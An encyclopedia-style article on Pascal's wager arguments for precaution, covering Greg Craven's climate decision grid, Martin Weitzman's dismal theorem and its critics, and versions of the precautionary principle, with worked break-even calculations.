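# Pascal's wager arguments for precaution about climate change and other catastrophic risks

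## Pascal's wager and Greg Craven's climate decision grid

A Pascal's wager argument for precaution is an argument for acting against a possible catastrophe because of how much people stand to lose, however unlikely the loss may be. Its defenders grant that the catastrophe may never come, but they hold that acting is still the better bet because the burden of a needless precaution is modest compared with the risk of losing nearly everything. The argument is named after Blaise Pascal (1623–1662), the French mathematician and philosopher, who argued this way for belief in God. In recent decades, writers have made similar arguments about climate change, genetically engineered crops, particle colliders and artificial intelligence, and critics often compare these arguments to Pascal's as a reproach.

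### Pascal's table

Pascal never finished the *Pensées*, the book that contains the wager, and left it as a collection of notes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* identifies three interleaved arguments in the relevant passage. In the simplest, a person who bets on God gains everything if God exists and loses nothing if He does not. Pascal then imagines an opponent who replies that he may be wagering too much. A religious life requires sacrifices, which are a loss if God does not exist.

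To answer that reply, Pascal needed a way to weigh a certain loss against an uncertain gain. The modern way to lay out his answer is a decision table, a grid with actions on one side, possible states of the world on the other, and an outcome in each cell.

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | infinite reward | some finite value |
| Wager against God | some finite value | some finite value |

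The expected value of an action is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose that one worldly life is worth 1, that wagering for God means giving it up, and that the prize is worth V lives. If God exists with probability p, wagering for Him has an expected value of p × V, and wagering against Him is worth 1. Wagering for God is therefore the better choice when p is greater than 1/V. Pascal starts from even odds, where a prize of two lives breaks even and a prize of three makes it imprudent to refuse. With a prize of a million lives, any chance greater than one in a million is enough.

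The prize in Pascal's wager is an eternity of happiness, which he treats as infinite. Any positive number multiplied by infinity is infinite, so the size of p doesn't affect the result as long as it is above zero. The argument therefore applies equally to someone who thinks God is 90% likely to exist and someone who thinks the chance is one in a trillion, but not to someone who puts the probability at exactly zero.

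Philosophers have disputed nearly every cell of the table. Some doubt that infinite value makes sense, or that a human being could enjoy it. Others raise the many-gods objection, that a different god might offer an infinite reward for the opposite choice. The wager's reliance on an infinite reward is what matters most for climate change. If the reward is finite, however large, a low enough probability makes the wager a bad one.

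### Craven's grid

In the spring of 2007, Greg Craven, a high school science teacher in Oregon, posted a nine-and-a-half-minute video on YouTube titled "The Most Terrifying Video You'll Ever See". In it, he draws a grid on a whiteboard that he had first tried out on his students. He later said in a Point of Inquiry podcast interview, *Greg Craven* (2009), that he was frustrated with people who would not act on global warming without certainty, which science cannot provide.

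Craven's whiteboard lecture drew millions of views, though the published counts differ. In December 2007 The Christian Science Monitor's *A rural teacher with global reach* reported more than 4 million views for the video and a sequel together. Johnson (2009), in *30 Seconds with... Greg Craven*, put the original alone at nearly seven million by June 2009. A month later the publisher of *What's the Worst That Could Happen?* (2009), Craven's book based on the video, advertised 7.2 million for the whole series, and in September Craven himself said seven and a half million. Berbeco's *This Week on Friday Flicks*, a notice of an award to Craven in 2015, gives both "6+ million" and "almost seven million". Some of these figures cover one video and others cover several, which probably explains much of the difference.

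Craven's grid has two columns for what people do and two rows for how the world turns out. He deliberately fills the cells with extreme outcomes.

| | A: significant action now | B: little or no action now |
|---|---|---|
| Warming is false | Money wasted; at worst, a global depression | No cost and no harm |
| Warming is true | Money spent, disaster averted | Economic collapse along with social and environmental catastrophe |

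Craven argues that people can choose the column but not the row, which nature determines. He calls arguing about whether warming is real "row thinking" and wants "column thinking" instead. Column B contains the one outcome that nobody could bear, so he thinks the sensible course is to avoid that column. IEMA (2008), a British environmental institute, repeated a line from a television report: "the risk of not acting far outweighs the risk of acting."

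Unlike in Pascal's simplest argument, action can turn out badly in Craven's grid, because column A includes a depression suffered for nothing. Craven also doesn't calculate an expected value. He compares the worst outcomes in the two columns and picks the column whose worst outcome is less bad, a rule that decision theorists call maximin. Because the rule needs no probabilities, Craven could promise a conclusion on which "the most hardened skeptic and the most panicked activist" could agree. Michael Oppenheimer, a Princeton geoscientist and IPCC author, told The Christian Science Monitor that the video conveyed the idea of risk management very effectively.

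### What the grid leaves out

A reader commenting on *A lesson in risk management* (2007), a blog post about the videos, asked at what point people should act, given that action also does harm. Craven's four-cell grid cannot answer that question, but it can be answered with a little algebra.

Let precaution cost c. Let the catastrophe cost L and have probability p, and let precaution remove a share r of the loss. Without precaution the expected loss is p × L. With it, people pay c for sure and still face an expected loss of p × (1 − r) × L. Acting is the cheaper course when

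c + p × (1 − r) × L < p × L,

which simplifies to p × r × L > c. The break-even probability, above which precaution is worth its cost, is therefore c/(rL).

If a precaution costs 2% of income and would halve the loss from a catastrophe that would otherwise cost 50%, the break-even probability of the catastrophe is 0.02/(0.5 × 0.5), or 8%. The other rows of this table change one number at a time.

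| Cost c | Loss L | Share removed r | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 0.5 | 8% |
| 2% | 100% | 0.5 | 4% |
| 2% | 50% | 0.1 | 40% |
| 20% | 50% | 0.5 | 80% |

The last row is awkward for Craven. He grants his opponents a global depression as the cost of acting. If that depression took 20% of income, acting would be justified only if catastrophe were at least 80% likely. If it took 25%, even certain catastrophe would only just justify acting. This generous concession works in the video only because the loss in the lower right-hand cell looks unlimited.

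However, nobody can lose more than all of their income, so if only lost income counts, the threshold cannot drop below 4% with c and r as in the example. A lower threshold requires counting other losses, such as deaths or the generations who would never live. If those made the loss worth ten times total income, the threshold would be 0.4%, and at a thousand times it would be 0.004%. The threshold approaches zero, and Craven's argument becomes Pascal's, only as L grows without limit.

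The calculation also assumes that a 50% loss is exactly 25 times as bad as a 2% loss. If losses hurt more as people get poorer, the threshold is lower.

### Giant mutant space hamsters

A rule that ignores probability will justify defences against any threat. Mises Daily's *Must We Do Something, Anything, about Global Warming?* made this objection by replacing the threat in Craven's script with Saddam Hussein's weapons of mass destruction. Nobody could prove that the weapons did not exist, and the worst case was beyond calculation, so by Craven's reasoning the United States had to invade Iraq. Taking action could also lead to the worst case, since the world might spend its wealth on warming and have none left for a bigger crisis.

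The same article makes a less familiar and better objection, which is that "do something" covers countless policies, each needing its own column, and some of them are useless. If everybody wore a badge against global warming, it would cost little and do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. In the terms used above, r would be zero, so the badges would not be worth buying however probable the catastrophe was. To know that cutting carbon emissions has a higher r than wearing badges, one has to know what causes warming, and that is the science Craven had hoped to do without. The article ends by wrongly calling the case for man-made warming a fraud, but neither objection depends on that claim.

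Craven conceded the main point almost at once. He told Point of Inquiry that within 24 hours people had "poked a very huge hole in the argument", and that "you do have to talk about some evidence". By his account, he read tens of thousands of critical comments and answered them in eight hours of videos. Kern (2009), in *A Heated Debate*, counted 78 of these videos, but none spread as widely as his first.

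The first chapter of Craven's book is subtitled "Or Giant Mutant Space Hamsters". According to *A glimpse of What's the Worst that Could Happen?*, an introduction to the chapter by the American science education group NCSE, it covers the probabilities and consequences of global warming and of "less likely scenarios", which presumably include the hamsters. Under the amended rule, as reported in an American Physical Society (APS) review of the book, people cannot be sure which row they are in, but they can estimate how probable each row is, and they control the columns.

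In the interview, Craven used the example of a seat belt. Drivers buckle up without being certain of a crash because they quickly judge that the belt is a small nuisance and that a crash is unlikely but could be catastrophic. An invasion of hamsters might be just as catastrophic, but no evidence makes it likely enough to justify precautions. The argument therefore depends on evidence again, but to estimate probabilities rather than to establish certainty.

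Most of the book is about how a layperson might estimate those odds when experts seem to contradict each other. Craven worries most about confirmation bias, the habit of noticing whatever supports what one already believes. He has readers write down what would change their minds about warming before they go further, and then assemble their own grids. He offers his own verdict as a worked example. He concludes that massive action is the best bet, even though he described a disaster that ends civilisation as "a really remote possibility", though less remote than it once looked.

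The amended argument answers the hamster objection but loses the original selling point, because a sceptic and an activist who disagree about p may now disagree about what to do. But they have less to settle than before. A sceptic who is 85% sure that warming will do no great harm still leaves a 15% chance that it will, and with the numbers above, an 8% chance is enough to justify the precaution. That sceptic therefore has reason to pay for it, while someone who puts the chance at 1% does not.

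### Which mistake is easier to undo

Seven years after the video, Dana Nuccitelli (2014), in *Time is running out on climate denial*, conceded that it leaves out the probabilities but defended its conclusion. He argued that a government can relax its policies if it finds it has cut carbon too far, whereas many effects of climate change are irreversible. Many measures need no drastic regulation, and some benefit the economy.

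Reversibility lowers the break-even probability. If a society that acts and then learns the threat was false can stop halfway, having spent 1% of income instead of 2%, the break-even probability drops from 8% to about 4.2%. Nuccitelli calls scaling policies back "relatively easy", which is too optimistic given closed factories and lost jobs, but his contrast between the two mistakes is still reasonably sound.

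In *Greg Craven's viral climate 'decision grid' video*, William Connolley, a British climate modeller turned blogger, called the video "terrible", though he accepts the science of warming and said that a bad argument for action does not justify inaction. He objected that the cell for action against a real threat contains only a happy face, when by Craven's own assumptions it should also contain the economic depression. His more serious objection was that Craven makes no attempt to assess the probability of the catastrophe cell, and so avoids the cost-benefit analysis (the comparison of a policy's expected costs and benefits on one scale) that the decision requires. Connolley also doubted that the grid could convert anybody, because people do not come to believe in God through Pascal's wager, and a determined denier can set the probability of catastrophe at zero, just as an atheist does with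 God.

Although he is a critic of ambitious climate policy, Bergkamp points out in *Decision theory and the doom scenario of climate catastrophe* that people can gather evidence about the climate, whereas no research programme will refine the probability that God exists. This difference is important because evidence could correct a climate denier's probability of zero in a way that it could not correct an atheist's.

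Connolley guessed that warming would cost perhaps 10 to 20% of world output by 2100, a range he gave from memory and thought rather high. If L is 10 to 20%, and c and r stay as they were, the break-even probability is between 20 and 40%. That is far above 8%, but Connolley was describing roughly what he expected to happen, so his figures may well support the precaution too. He also thought that if the climate began to look catastrophic, the world would probably have time to go into emergency mode. His main disagreement with Nuccitelli is about this timing. Waiting does little harm if late action still works, but much of the warming that people have caused by then will outlast the emergency.

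### The cells today

The top row of Craven's grid, which assumes that human-caused climate change isn't real, no longer applies. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, called it unequivocal that human influence has warmed the planet. The severity of future warming is still uncertain. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projected warming of about 2.8°C above pre-industrial temperatures this century under current policies, and 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries carry out their pledges in full.

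The cost in column A also looks different now. The International Renewable Energy Agency reported in July 2025 that 91% of the large-scale renewable capacity commissioned in 2024 produced electricity more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil-fuel alternative. Grids and storage still cost money, as does cleaning up steel, cement and aviation, so c is not zero, but it is no longer reasonable to enter a global depression in the cell.

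A grid for the present would have rows for degrees of severity. Suppose, for illustration, a 60% chance that warming costs 2% of income, a 35% chance that it costs 10%, and a 5% chance that it costs 50%. The expected loss is 1.2 + 3.5 + 2.5, or 7.2% of income. A precaution that removes half of it saves 3.6% and is worth its price of 2%. A 5% chance of catastrophe would not have reached the 8% threshold on its own, but the ordinary damage makes up the difference, so the precaution is justified without a wager on the worst case. The expected loss still depends on the last row, where both the 5% and the 50% are guesses about conditions no one has observed, and economists disagree about how fast the probabilities shrink as the losses grow.

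## Martin Weitzman's dismal theorem and its critics

Much of the disagreement about how fast the probabilities shrink goes back to Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist. Cost-benefit analysts usually ignore sufficiently rare outcomes, assuming they add little to the total. Weitzman showed that under common economic assumptions these outcomes can outweigh everything else, and that no finite amount of data rules this out. He derived something close to Pascal's infinite stake with tools that climate economists already used.

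### Two curves with the same middle

Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. In 2007 the IPCC judged that it was probably between 2 and 4.5°C, with a best estimate of 3°C, and that much higher values were possible. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2011) fitted two curves to this judgement. Both give a 50% chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 3°C and a 15% chance that it exceeds 4.5°C.

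| Climate sensitivity above | Fat-tailed curve (power law) | Thin-tailed curve (normal) |
|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 50% | 50% |
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 6% | 2% |
| 10°C | 1.4% | 0.00007% |
| 12°C | 0.8% | 0.00000003% |

In a fat tail, extreme outcomes become rarer slowly. Under this power law, the probability of exceeding a threshold falls by a factor of about eight each time the threshold doubles, however high it already is. In a thin tail, probabilities fall at least exponentially fast, and under the normal curve each further degree cuts them by a larger factor than the one before. At 10°C the two curves differ by a factor of 20,000, but they are hard to tell apart using data from the middle of the range, where they are similar.

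### The race in the tail

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) compared the present with a single future period about two centuries away. He set consumption today at 1 and treated future consumption, after accounting for all climate damage, as an unknown number C. He then asked how much consumption it is worth giving up now for one more guaranteed unit in the future period.

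The answer depends partly on how poor people will be. Relative risk aversion, written η, measures how steeply the value of extra consumption rises as people become poorer. If η is constant, marginal utility, the value of one more unit of consumption C, is 1/C^η. With η = 2, a typical choice, an extra unit is worth four times as much to a society that has lost half its consumption, and 10,000 times as much to one that has lost 99%.

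It also depends on the chance of becoming that poor. Let Y be the natural logarithm of C, so that marginal utility is e^(−ηY). If Y follows a normal curve with a known mean μ and a known spread s, the sacrifice worth making is

β × e^(−ημ + η²s²/2),

where β discounts for time. This number is finite, and economists use formulas like it in thousands of papers.

But nobody knows the spread s. Weitzman assumes that people estimate it from n observations, starting from a prior belief in which the weight on a spread falls as 1/s^k, so large spreads get little weight but never none. Averaging over the spreads consistent with the data turns the normal curve for Y into a Student-t curve, which looks almost the same in the middle but has fat tails that shrink only as a power law with exponent n + k.

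Suppose that n + k = 10 and η = 2. A future with 0.0045% of today's consumption (Y = −10) is then about 1,000 times less probable than one with 0.7% (Y = −5), but an extra unit of consumption is worth 22,000 times as much there. Doubling Y again, to −20, makes the outcome another 1,000 times less probable and the extra unit 485 million times more valuable. The probability falls as a power of Y while marginal utility rises exponentially, and an exponential eventually exceeds any power, so the expected value of the extra unit has no finite limit. More data raise n, which means marginal utility outweighs the falling probability only at lower levels of consumption, but it still does so however large n is. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem and interpreted it as a "generalized precautionary principle".

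### A floor under consumption

Weitzman set a floor under consumption, a starvation level below which a society dies. This keeps the amount worth sacrificing finite, so he did not conclude that the world should spend everything it has on the climate. The floor's height depends on λ, a parameter for the value of civilisation, modelled on the value people place on their own lives. He put λ at about 100 for an individual, which means that person would accept an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death in return for about 1% more consumption. For civilisation λ should be much larger, but nobody knows by how much. In its exact form, the dismal theorem is that the amount worth sacrificing grows without limit as λ does.

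With η = 2, the floor lies at 1/(1 + λ), the utility of consuming C is 1 + λ − 1/C, and death counts as 0. Life at today's consumption is therefore worth λ. Paying a share w of consumption to remove a risk q of extinction is just worthwhile when

1 + λ − 1/(1 − w) = (1 − q) × λ,

which gives w = qλ/(1 + qλ).

| Risk removed (q) | λ = 100 | λ = 1,000 | λ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 33% | 83% | 98% |
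| 0.01% | 1% | 9% | 50% |

The 83% is Weitzman's own example. As with the break-even probability for Craven's grid, the answer depends on a probability multiplied by a loss. A large enough λ will therefore justify heavy spending against any risk. Weitzman later called the infinity in his theorem "a side show". A floor removes the infinity, but the amount worth paying then depends on a number that no one can measure.

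### How fat is the tail?

Weitzman's evidence for a fat tail came from 22 studies of climate sensitivity that the IPCC had cited in 2007. He estimated that together they implied a 5% chance of a sensitivity above 7°C and a 1% chance of one above 10°C. He then allowed for the carbon that warming would release from soils and permafrost. Climate sensitivity is roughly 1.2/(1 − g), where 1.2°C is the warming without feedbacks and g measures their strength. Weitzman added 0.067 to g, which raises a sensitivity of 3°C to only 3.6°C but one of 10°C to nearly 23°C. He rounded the results to a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, and described them as "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

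His main critic was William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who built DICE, a widely used model of the economy and the climate. Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, accepted that the choice of distribution matters but concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He objected to averaging the upper ends of the 22 studies, because properly combining partly independent studies should narrow the uncertainty. Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, replied that most of the studies use different models rather than repeating one measurement. He added that he would still find the tail disturbing even if the objection cut a 5% probability to 2%.

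Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, proposed an upper bound on climate sensitivity. Antarctic ice cores show temperature and carbon dioxide rising and falling together over 400,000 years. Temperature also affects carbon dioxide, so attributing the whole correlation to carbon dioxide's effect on temperature must overestimate climate sensitivity. That overestimate is around 12°C, and Nordhaus would cut the distribution off there, which removes the infinity in Weitzman's theorem.

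Weitzman answered that a limit on temperature does not imply a limit on harm. Millner's *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (2013) strengthened this reply. He granted that warming by any given date may well have a limit, because a more sensitive climate takes longer to warm fully. But the usual models assume that people will have something to consume at any temperature, even one at which blood would boil. If consumption can reach zero at a temperature below the limit, the infinity returns.

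In its Sixth Assessment in 2021, the IPCC kept the best estimate of 3°C but narrowed the range around it, giving 2 to 5°C as very likely, which leaves about a 5% chance of more than 5°C. A power law through those points puts the chance of more than 20°C at about 0.01%, or 0.3% with Weitzman's extra feedback, so his 1% now looks too high. But the assessment does not settle the shape of the tail, and a normal curve through the same points, with the same feedback, puts the chance at less than one in ten million.

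Two papers point to higher values of climate sensitivity within the ordinary range. Myhre and colleagues (2025), in *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint for low climate sensitivity models*, found that the least sensitive models fit poorly with satellite measurements of the heat the planet is gaining. Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Global Warming Has Accelerated*, estimated a sensitivity of about 4.5°C. A sensitivity that high would make the expected damage considerably worse, but it is still far from 10°C.

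Nordhaus also looked for a fat tail in economic history. He collected ten-year falls in output per person for 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and found that large falls become rarer as a power law with an exponent of about 4.2. By his calculation, the infinity appears only if relative risk aversion exceeds the exponent plus one, or about 5.2, and Weitzman had assumed 2. For falls of more than 70% the exponent was only 2.4, though this figure rests on few cases. These disasters are a weak guide to a global one because they struck single countries in a world that could still trade with them and send aid.

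### From a price to a policy

The theorem concerns how much present consumption people would give up for one sure unit of future consumption. Nordhaus pointed out that it does not include the effect of any policy. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, for instance, the harm they would do could not affect any decision.

The economists Horowitz and Lange, and separately Karp, made a related objection, set out by Millner, that distinguishes marginal from total willingness to pay. Infinite willingness to pay for the first unit means only that people should set something aside, and each further unit is worth less. Suppose there is a 1% chance that future consumption will be zero and a 99% chance that it will be 1, and that people can store consumption safely. With η = 2 and no discounting, the first unit stored is infinitely valuable, but the best amount to store is only about 13% of present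 consumption. If the chance of ruin is 1 in 10,000, the best amount is about 3%.

Karp added that the best amount depends on the discount rate about as much as on the probability of catastrophe, whereas Weitzman had suggested that the tail could make discounting secondary. *High Impact, Low Probability* (2011), a modelling study with fat-tailed inputs, partly supports both. Its welfare estimates depended strongly on tail risks, but discounting could still matter.

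Millner replied that the climate offers no safe store. Carbon dioxide stays in the air so long that a catastrophe remains possible under a wide range of policies, and cutting emissions only makes it less probable. He therefore replaced the sure transfer with a policy that changes the odds of each temperature T. If damages grow as T^γ at high temperatures and the probability density of warming falls as 1/T^a, expected welfare is finite only if

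a > 1 + γ × (η − 1).

A simple physical model of climate feedbacks gives a = 2. With that value and quadratic damages (γ = 2), welfare converges only if η is below 1.5. At Weitzman's η = 2 it diverges, and if no policy thins the tail, it diverges under every option.

Millner's repair works, but it is sensitive to its inputs. The fat-tailed curve that Weitzman drew in 2011 corresponds to an a of about 4. With quadratic damages, welfare then stays finite up to an η of about 2.5. Weitzman elsewhere estimated much steeper damages, with γ at about 6.7, which lower the limit to about 1.4. The dismal result therefore requires both a fat tail in temperature and damages that grow fast enough.

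### Utility near zero

Millner accepted another of Nordhaus's objections, about the utility function. When η is above 1, utility falls to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero, which gives the theorem its equivalent of Pascal's infinite stake. Nordhaus imagined an asteroid that the world could deflect for $10 trillion. This utility function, with no floor, implies that the world should pay even if the chance of an impact were one in 10^1,000,000. Real societies, however, tolerate tiny risks of catastrophe when removing them would be prohibitively expensive.

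Weitzman replied that Nordhaus uses the same function in all his own models, so Nordhaus's results must also depend on a doubtful assumption. This is a fair criticism of those models, but it gives no reason to accept the function.

Millner tried a similar utility function that stays finite at zero consumption. This removes the infinity, and outcomes that are improbable enough no longer affect which policy is best. But someone must still decide how bad the worst outcome is. When Millner varied one parameter of the new function from 0.001 to 1, the value of a certain unit of future consumption changed by a factor of about 100 million. Asking people what they would pay to avoid a catastrophe may not settle this either. Millner showed that total welfare can be infinitely negative even if every individual's utility is finite, because a few extremely risk-averse people can dominate the sum.

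Nordhaus and Weitzman, the two main opponents, ended closer together than they began. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, found no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies. Weitzman (2014), in *Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon*, wrote that catastrophic risks "could in theory" greatly strengthen the case for cutting emissions if the tail is fat enough and relative risk aversion is above 1.

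### A test on the models

Anthoff and Tol (2021), in *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, looked for fat tails in the models that governments use to set climate policy. They ran DICE, FUND and PAGE 100,000 times each with randomly varied inputs and recorded the social cost of carbon, which is the monetary value of the harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. They then estimated the exponent of each distribution's tail. In the dismal case, the exponent is below 1 and the average does not exist, so the mean of the runs never converges, however many there are. They called a tail thin if the exponent was 2 or more.

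Anthoff and Tol's results were mixed. The exponent was above 6 in DICE and above 3 in PAGE at every discount rate they tried. In FUND it was between about 0.5 and 0.8 when they discounted future welfare by only 0.1% a year, but above 2 on most of their estimates at 3% a year. They also analysed 2,786 published estimates from 148 papers, for which the exponent was slightly above 1, too close to rule out a value below 1.

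The thin tails result partly from the modellers' choices. PAGE draws its uncertain inputs from distributions with a fixed maximum, and DICE treats damage as a fraction of output that is always less than the whole. Weitzman had complained that DICE's formula, extended to 10°C of warming, removes only 19% of output, though he acknowledged that Nordhaus never meant it for such temperatures. The fat tail in FUND shows that the dismal result can arise in a far more detailed model than Weitzman's, though, like the thin tails, it is not a measurement of the climate.

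### Two advisers

Governments must choose a policy without knowing which tail is right. Weitzman compared their position to that of a homeowner with two equally credible advisers. One says that fire insurance is unnecessary because so few such houses burn down, and the other recommends full cover. Weitzman thought it would be wrong to toss a coin, because being uninsured in a fire is much worse than paying for insurance that turns out to be unnecessary.

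Suppose a homeowner can pay $200 to insure against a fire that would cost her $500,000. The first adviser puts the risk at 1 in 10,000, which makes the cover worth $50, and the second puts it at 1 in 1,000, which makes it worth $500. If she trusts them equally, she should value the cover at $275. If she gives the first adviser 60% of the weight and the second 40%, she should value it at $230. That is still more than the premium, so she should buy the cover against the advice of the person she trusts more.

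Quiggin (2018) notes in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter* that the IPCC uses "extremely unlikely" for probabilities up to 5%, and that most of the risks people insure against fall within that range.

If the homeowner gives the more worried adviser less than a third of the weight, the cover is worth less than $200 and she should not buy it. She can work out that threshold because she knows what the house is worth. If the possible loss had no limit, any positive weight on his view would justify buying the cover, so applying the comparison to the climate requires a finite λ that somebody can defend.

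## How the precautionary principle differs from a wager

The precautionary principle that governments have written into treaties requires much less than Weitzman's theorem, which he called a generalized precautionary principle. The precautionary principle is a family of rules that call for or permit action against serious threats before the science is certain. North Sea countries adopted one in 1987 to control pollutants. These rules range from some that are hardly wagers at all to others that are very close to Pascal's.

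### From Rio to Wingspread

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. It bars states from using a lack of full scientific certainty to justify delaying cost-effective measures where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage". The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which governments signed at the same summit, contains almost the same rule in Article 3. It goes a little further by declaring that the parties "should take precautionary measures" against the causes of climate change. But it leaves open how much they should do and adds that climate policies should be cost-effective.

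The Rio rule does not require anyone to act. Turner and Hartzell (2004) point out in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that someone who takes no precautions still complies with it, as long as they do not justify this by citing scientific uncertainty. A minister may refuse to cut emissions because the cuts cost too much, but not because the science is unsettled. In the break-even test, the rule forbids a government from treating p as zero just because the harm is unproven, but lets it decide the rest of the calculation.

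A much stronger version appears in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *The Precautionary Principle* (1998). Scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists agreed on it that January at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm" to health or the environment, even if some causal links are not fully established. It does not require the harm to be serious or the measures to be cost-effective.

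Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, wrote in *Precautions & nature* that no reasonable person could object to weak versions of the precautionary principle, but that strong versions would require a fundamental rethinking of regulation. He counts the Rio Declaration's version as weak. The comparison with Pascal's wager is therefore an effective objection only to strong versions.

### The catastrophe principle

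In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson showed in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* that versions of the principle share a structure. Each has a damage condition, which specifies the kind of harm that matters, and a knowledge condition, which specifies how much people must know about the link between the activity and the harm. If both are met, the rule prescribes a remedy, from more research to a ban. In the Rio rule, the damage must be serious or irreversible and the knowledge may fall short of certainty, but the remedy is only to stop using uncertainty as an excuse.

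Manson then set the damage condition at catastrophe and the knowledge condition at mere possibility, the lowest level it can take. The result, which he called the catastrophe principle, requires a remedy whenever, for all anyone knows, an activity might lead to catastrophe. Its decision table is the same as Pascal's, except that the infinite value is a loss for refusing to act instead of a reward for wagering.

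| | The activity leads to catastrophe | The activity is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the remedy | finite cost | finite cost |
| Carry on | infinite loss | finite benefit |

As in Pascal's wager, the stake has to be infinite, or the rule has to treat it as infinite. Few people defend a rule this extreme. Haller's *A Prudential Argument for Precaution under Uncertainty and High Risk* openly borrows from Pascal but applies the argument to catastrophes that models of global systems predict, which is a higher standard than mere possibility.

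### A depression and a nuclear war

Manson's objection to the catastrophe principle is a version of the many-gods objection. As Turner and Hartzell put it, for all anyone knows, God rewards people who proportion their beliefs to the evidence and severely punishes those who believe in order to avoid future harm. Remedies can backfire in the same way. Manson imagined that cuts in greenhouse gas emissions might cause a worldwide depression that brings militarist regimes to power and leads to nuclear war. This story is far-fetched, but the catastrophe principle applies to any possible catastrophe, so it both requires the cuts and forbids them.

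According to the hamster objection, a rule that ignores probabilities requires too many precautions. Manson's example shows that such a rule gives no reason to choose any precaution over its opposite.

A reckless policy could also turn out well. In *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, an early workshop draft, Rendall (2017) supposes that the United States tears up its climate commitments and burns as much fossil fuel as it can. This might set off runaway warming, but it might also lead voters to elect the country's first Green government, or persuade benevolent aliens to step in. If the stakes are infinite, this policy and a cautious one both have an infinite expected gain and an infinite expected loss, and no one can subtract one infinity from another.

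With finite stakes, however, the risk of the remedy fits easily into the break-even test. Let precaution itself bring a loss of size L with probability q. Acting now pays when

p × r × L > c + q × L.

The earlier precaution costs 2% of income and halves a 50% loss. If the probability of catastrophe, p, is 10%, the precaution saves an expected 2.5% of income, so it is worth buying if it is safe. If it has a 2% chance of causing an equal catastrophe, its full cost rises to 3% of income and it is not worth buying. This added risk raises the break-even probability from 8% to 12%. The next table keeps p at 10% and varies the size of the loss, with all amounts in percent of a year's income. Losses above 100 include harms other than lost income.

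| Loss L | Saved by acting | Full cost if q = 0 | Full cost if q = 2% | Full cost if q = 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 100 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 2 | 22 | 62 |

At q = 2%, acting loses when L is 50 but wins when L is 100 or more. At q = 6%, it loses at every size. Dividing the inequality by L shows that acting wins when p × r exceeds q + c/L. As L grows, c/L shrinks towards zero, so for a vast loss the ordinary cost of precaution becomes negligible and the result depends on whether p × r exceeds q. Here p × r is 5%, so a larger catastrophe strengthens the case for a precaution with a q of 2% and weakens it for one with a q of 6%.

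Manson's chain of events makes little difference to this comparison, even with generous probabilities. Suppose emission cuts have a 10% chance of causing a depression, such a depression has a 10% chance of bringing militarists to power, and they have a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war. Then q is 0.1%, and with L at 50 the full cost of acting rises only from 2 to 2.05.

### Vast but finite

Rendall replies to Manson that the devastation of the planet would be worse than every disaster in recorded history, but the loss would still be finite, so probabilities still count. Cutting emissions and increasing them might each lead to permanent impoverishment, but he thinks increasing them is much more likely to. In *Climate change and the threat of disaster* (2011), he had already proposed minimising expected deprivation across a vast number of future generations, a goal that involves no infinities.

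This reply preserves the argument for climate policy, but it makes the result very sensitive to small differences in probability. If the loss were worth a million years of total income, a precaution costing 2% of one year's income would be worthwhile as soon as p × r exceeded q by 2 in 100 million. Nobody can estimate either number that precisely. Rendall discusses an example adapted from the philosopher Jon Elster, in which television broadcasts attract visitors from space. The visitors might destroy the Earth or save it from something else, and the two probabilities are unlikely to cancel exactly. Rendall asks whether a vague hunch about which is greater should decide whether to broadcast *The Simpsons*, and he does not dismiss the question out of hand.

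He keeps the principle usable by restricting it to a few truly apocalyptic threats. For most actions, he argues, people have no more reason to think that acting is riskier than to think that abstaining is. Climate change is different because scientists have a well-developed theory, supported by evidence, of why more greenhouse gas is more dangerous than less. That is a good reason to believe that p × r is larger than q, even without a precise figure for either.

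### Conditions for acting on the worst case

The philosopher Henry Shue made this kind of evidence a formal requirement. In *Deadly Delays, Saving Opportunities* (2010), he argued that people should act promptly, without waiting for a precise probability, if three conditions hold. The possible loss must be massive. The mechanism that would cause it must be well understood, and the circumstances that set it off must already be building up. Finally, prevention must not cost too much.

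The condition about the mechanism excludes space hamsters and visiting aliens. It counts less decisively against Manson's nuclear war example. The depression of the 1930s did help militarists to power, so the mechanism has some precedent, but it is hard to argue that solar panels are creating the conditions for another depression. Shue's test still relies partly on probability, because an understood mechanism whose conditions are accumulating is evidence that p is well above zero. The test's limit on costs takes account of c.

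In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), Stephen Gardiner, another climate ethicist, accepted maximin, the rule behind Craven's grid, but only under conditions he adapted from the political philosopher John Rawls. *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024) sets out Rawls's reasoning. People must choose irreversibly between two well-defined options without any idea of the probabilities. If the worst result of one option is acceptable and the worst result of the other is intolerable, it is rational to choose the first. Gardiner added that the outcomes considered must be realistic.

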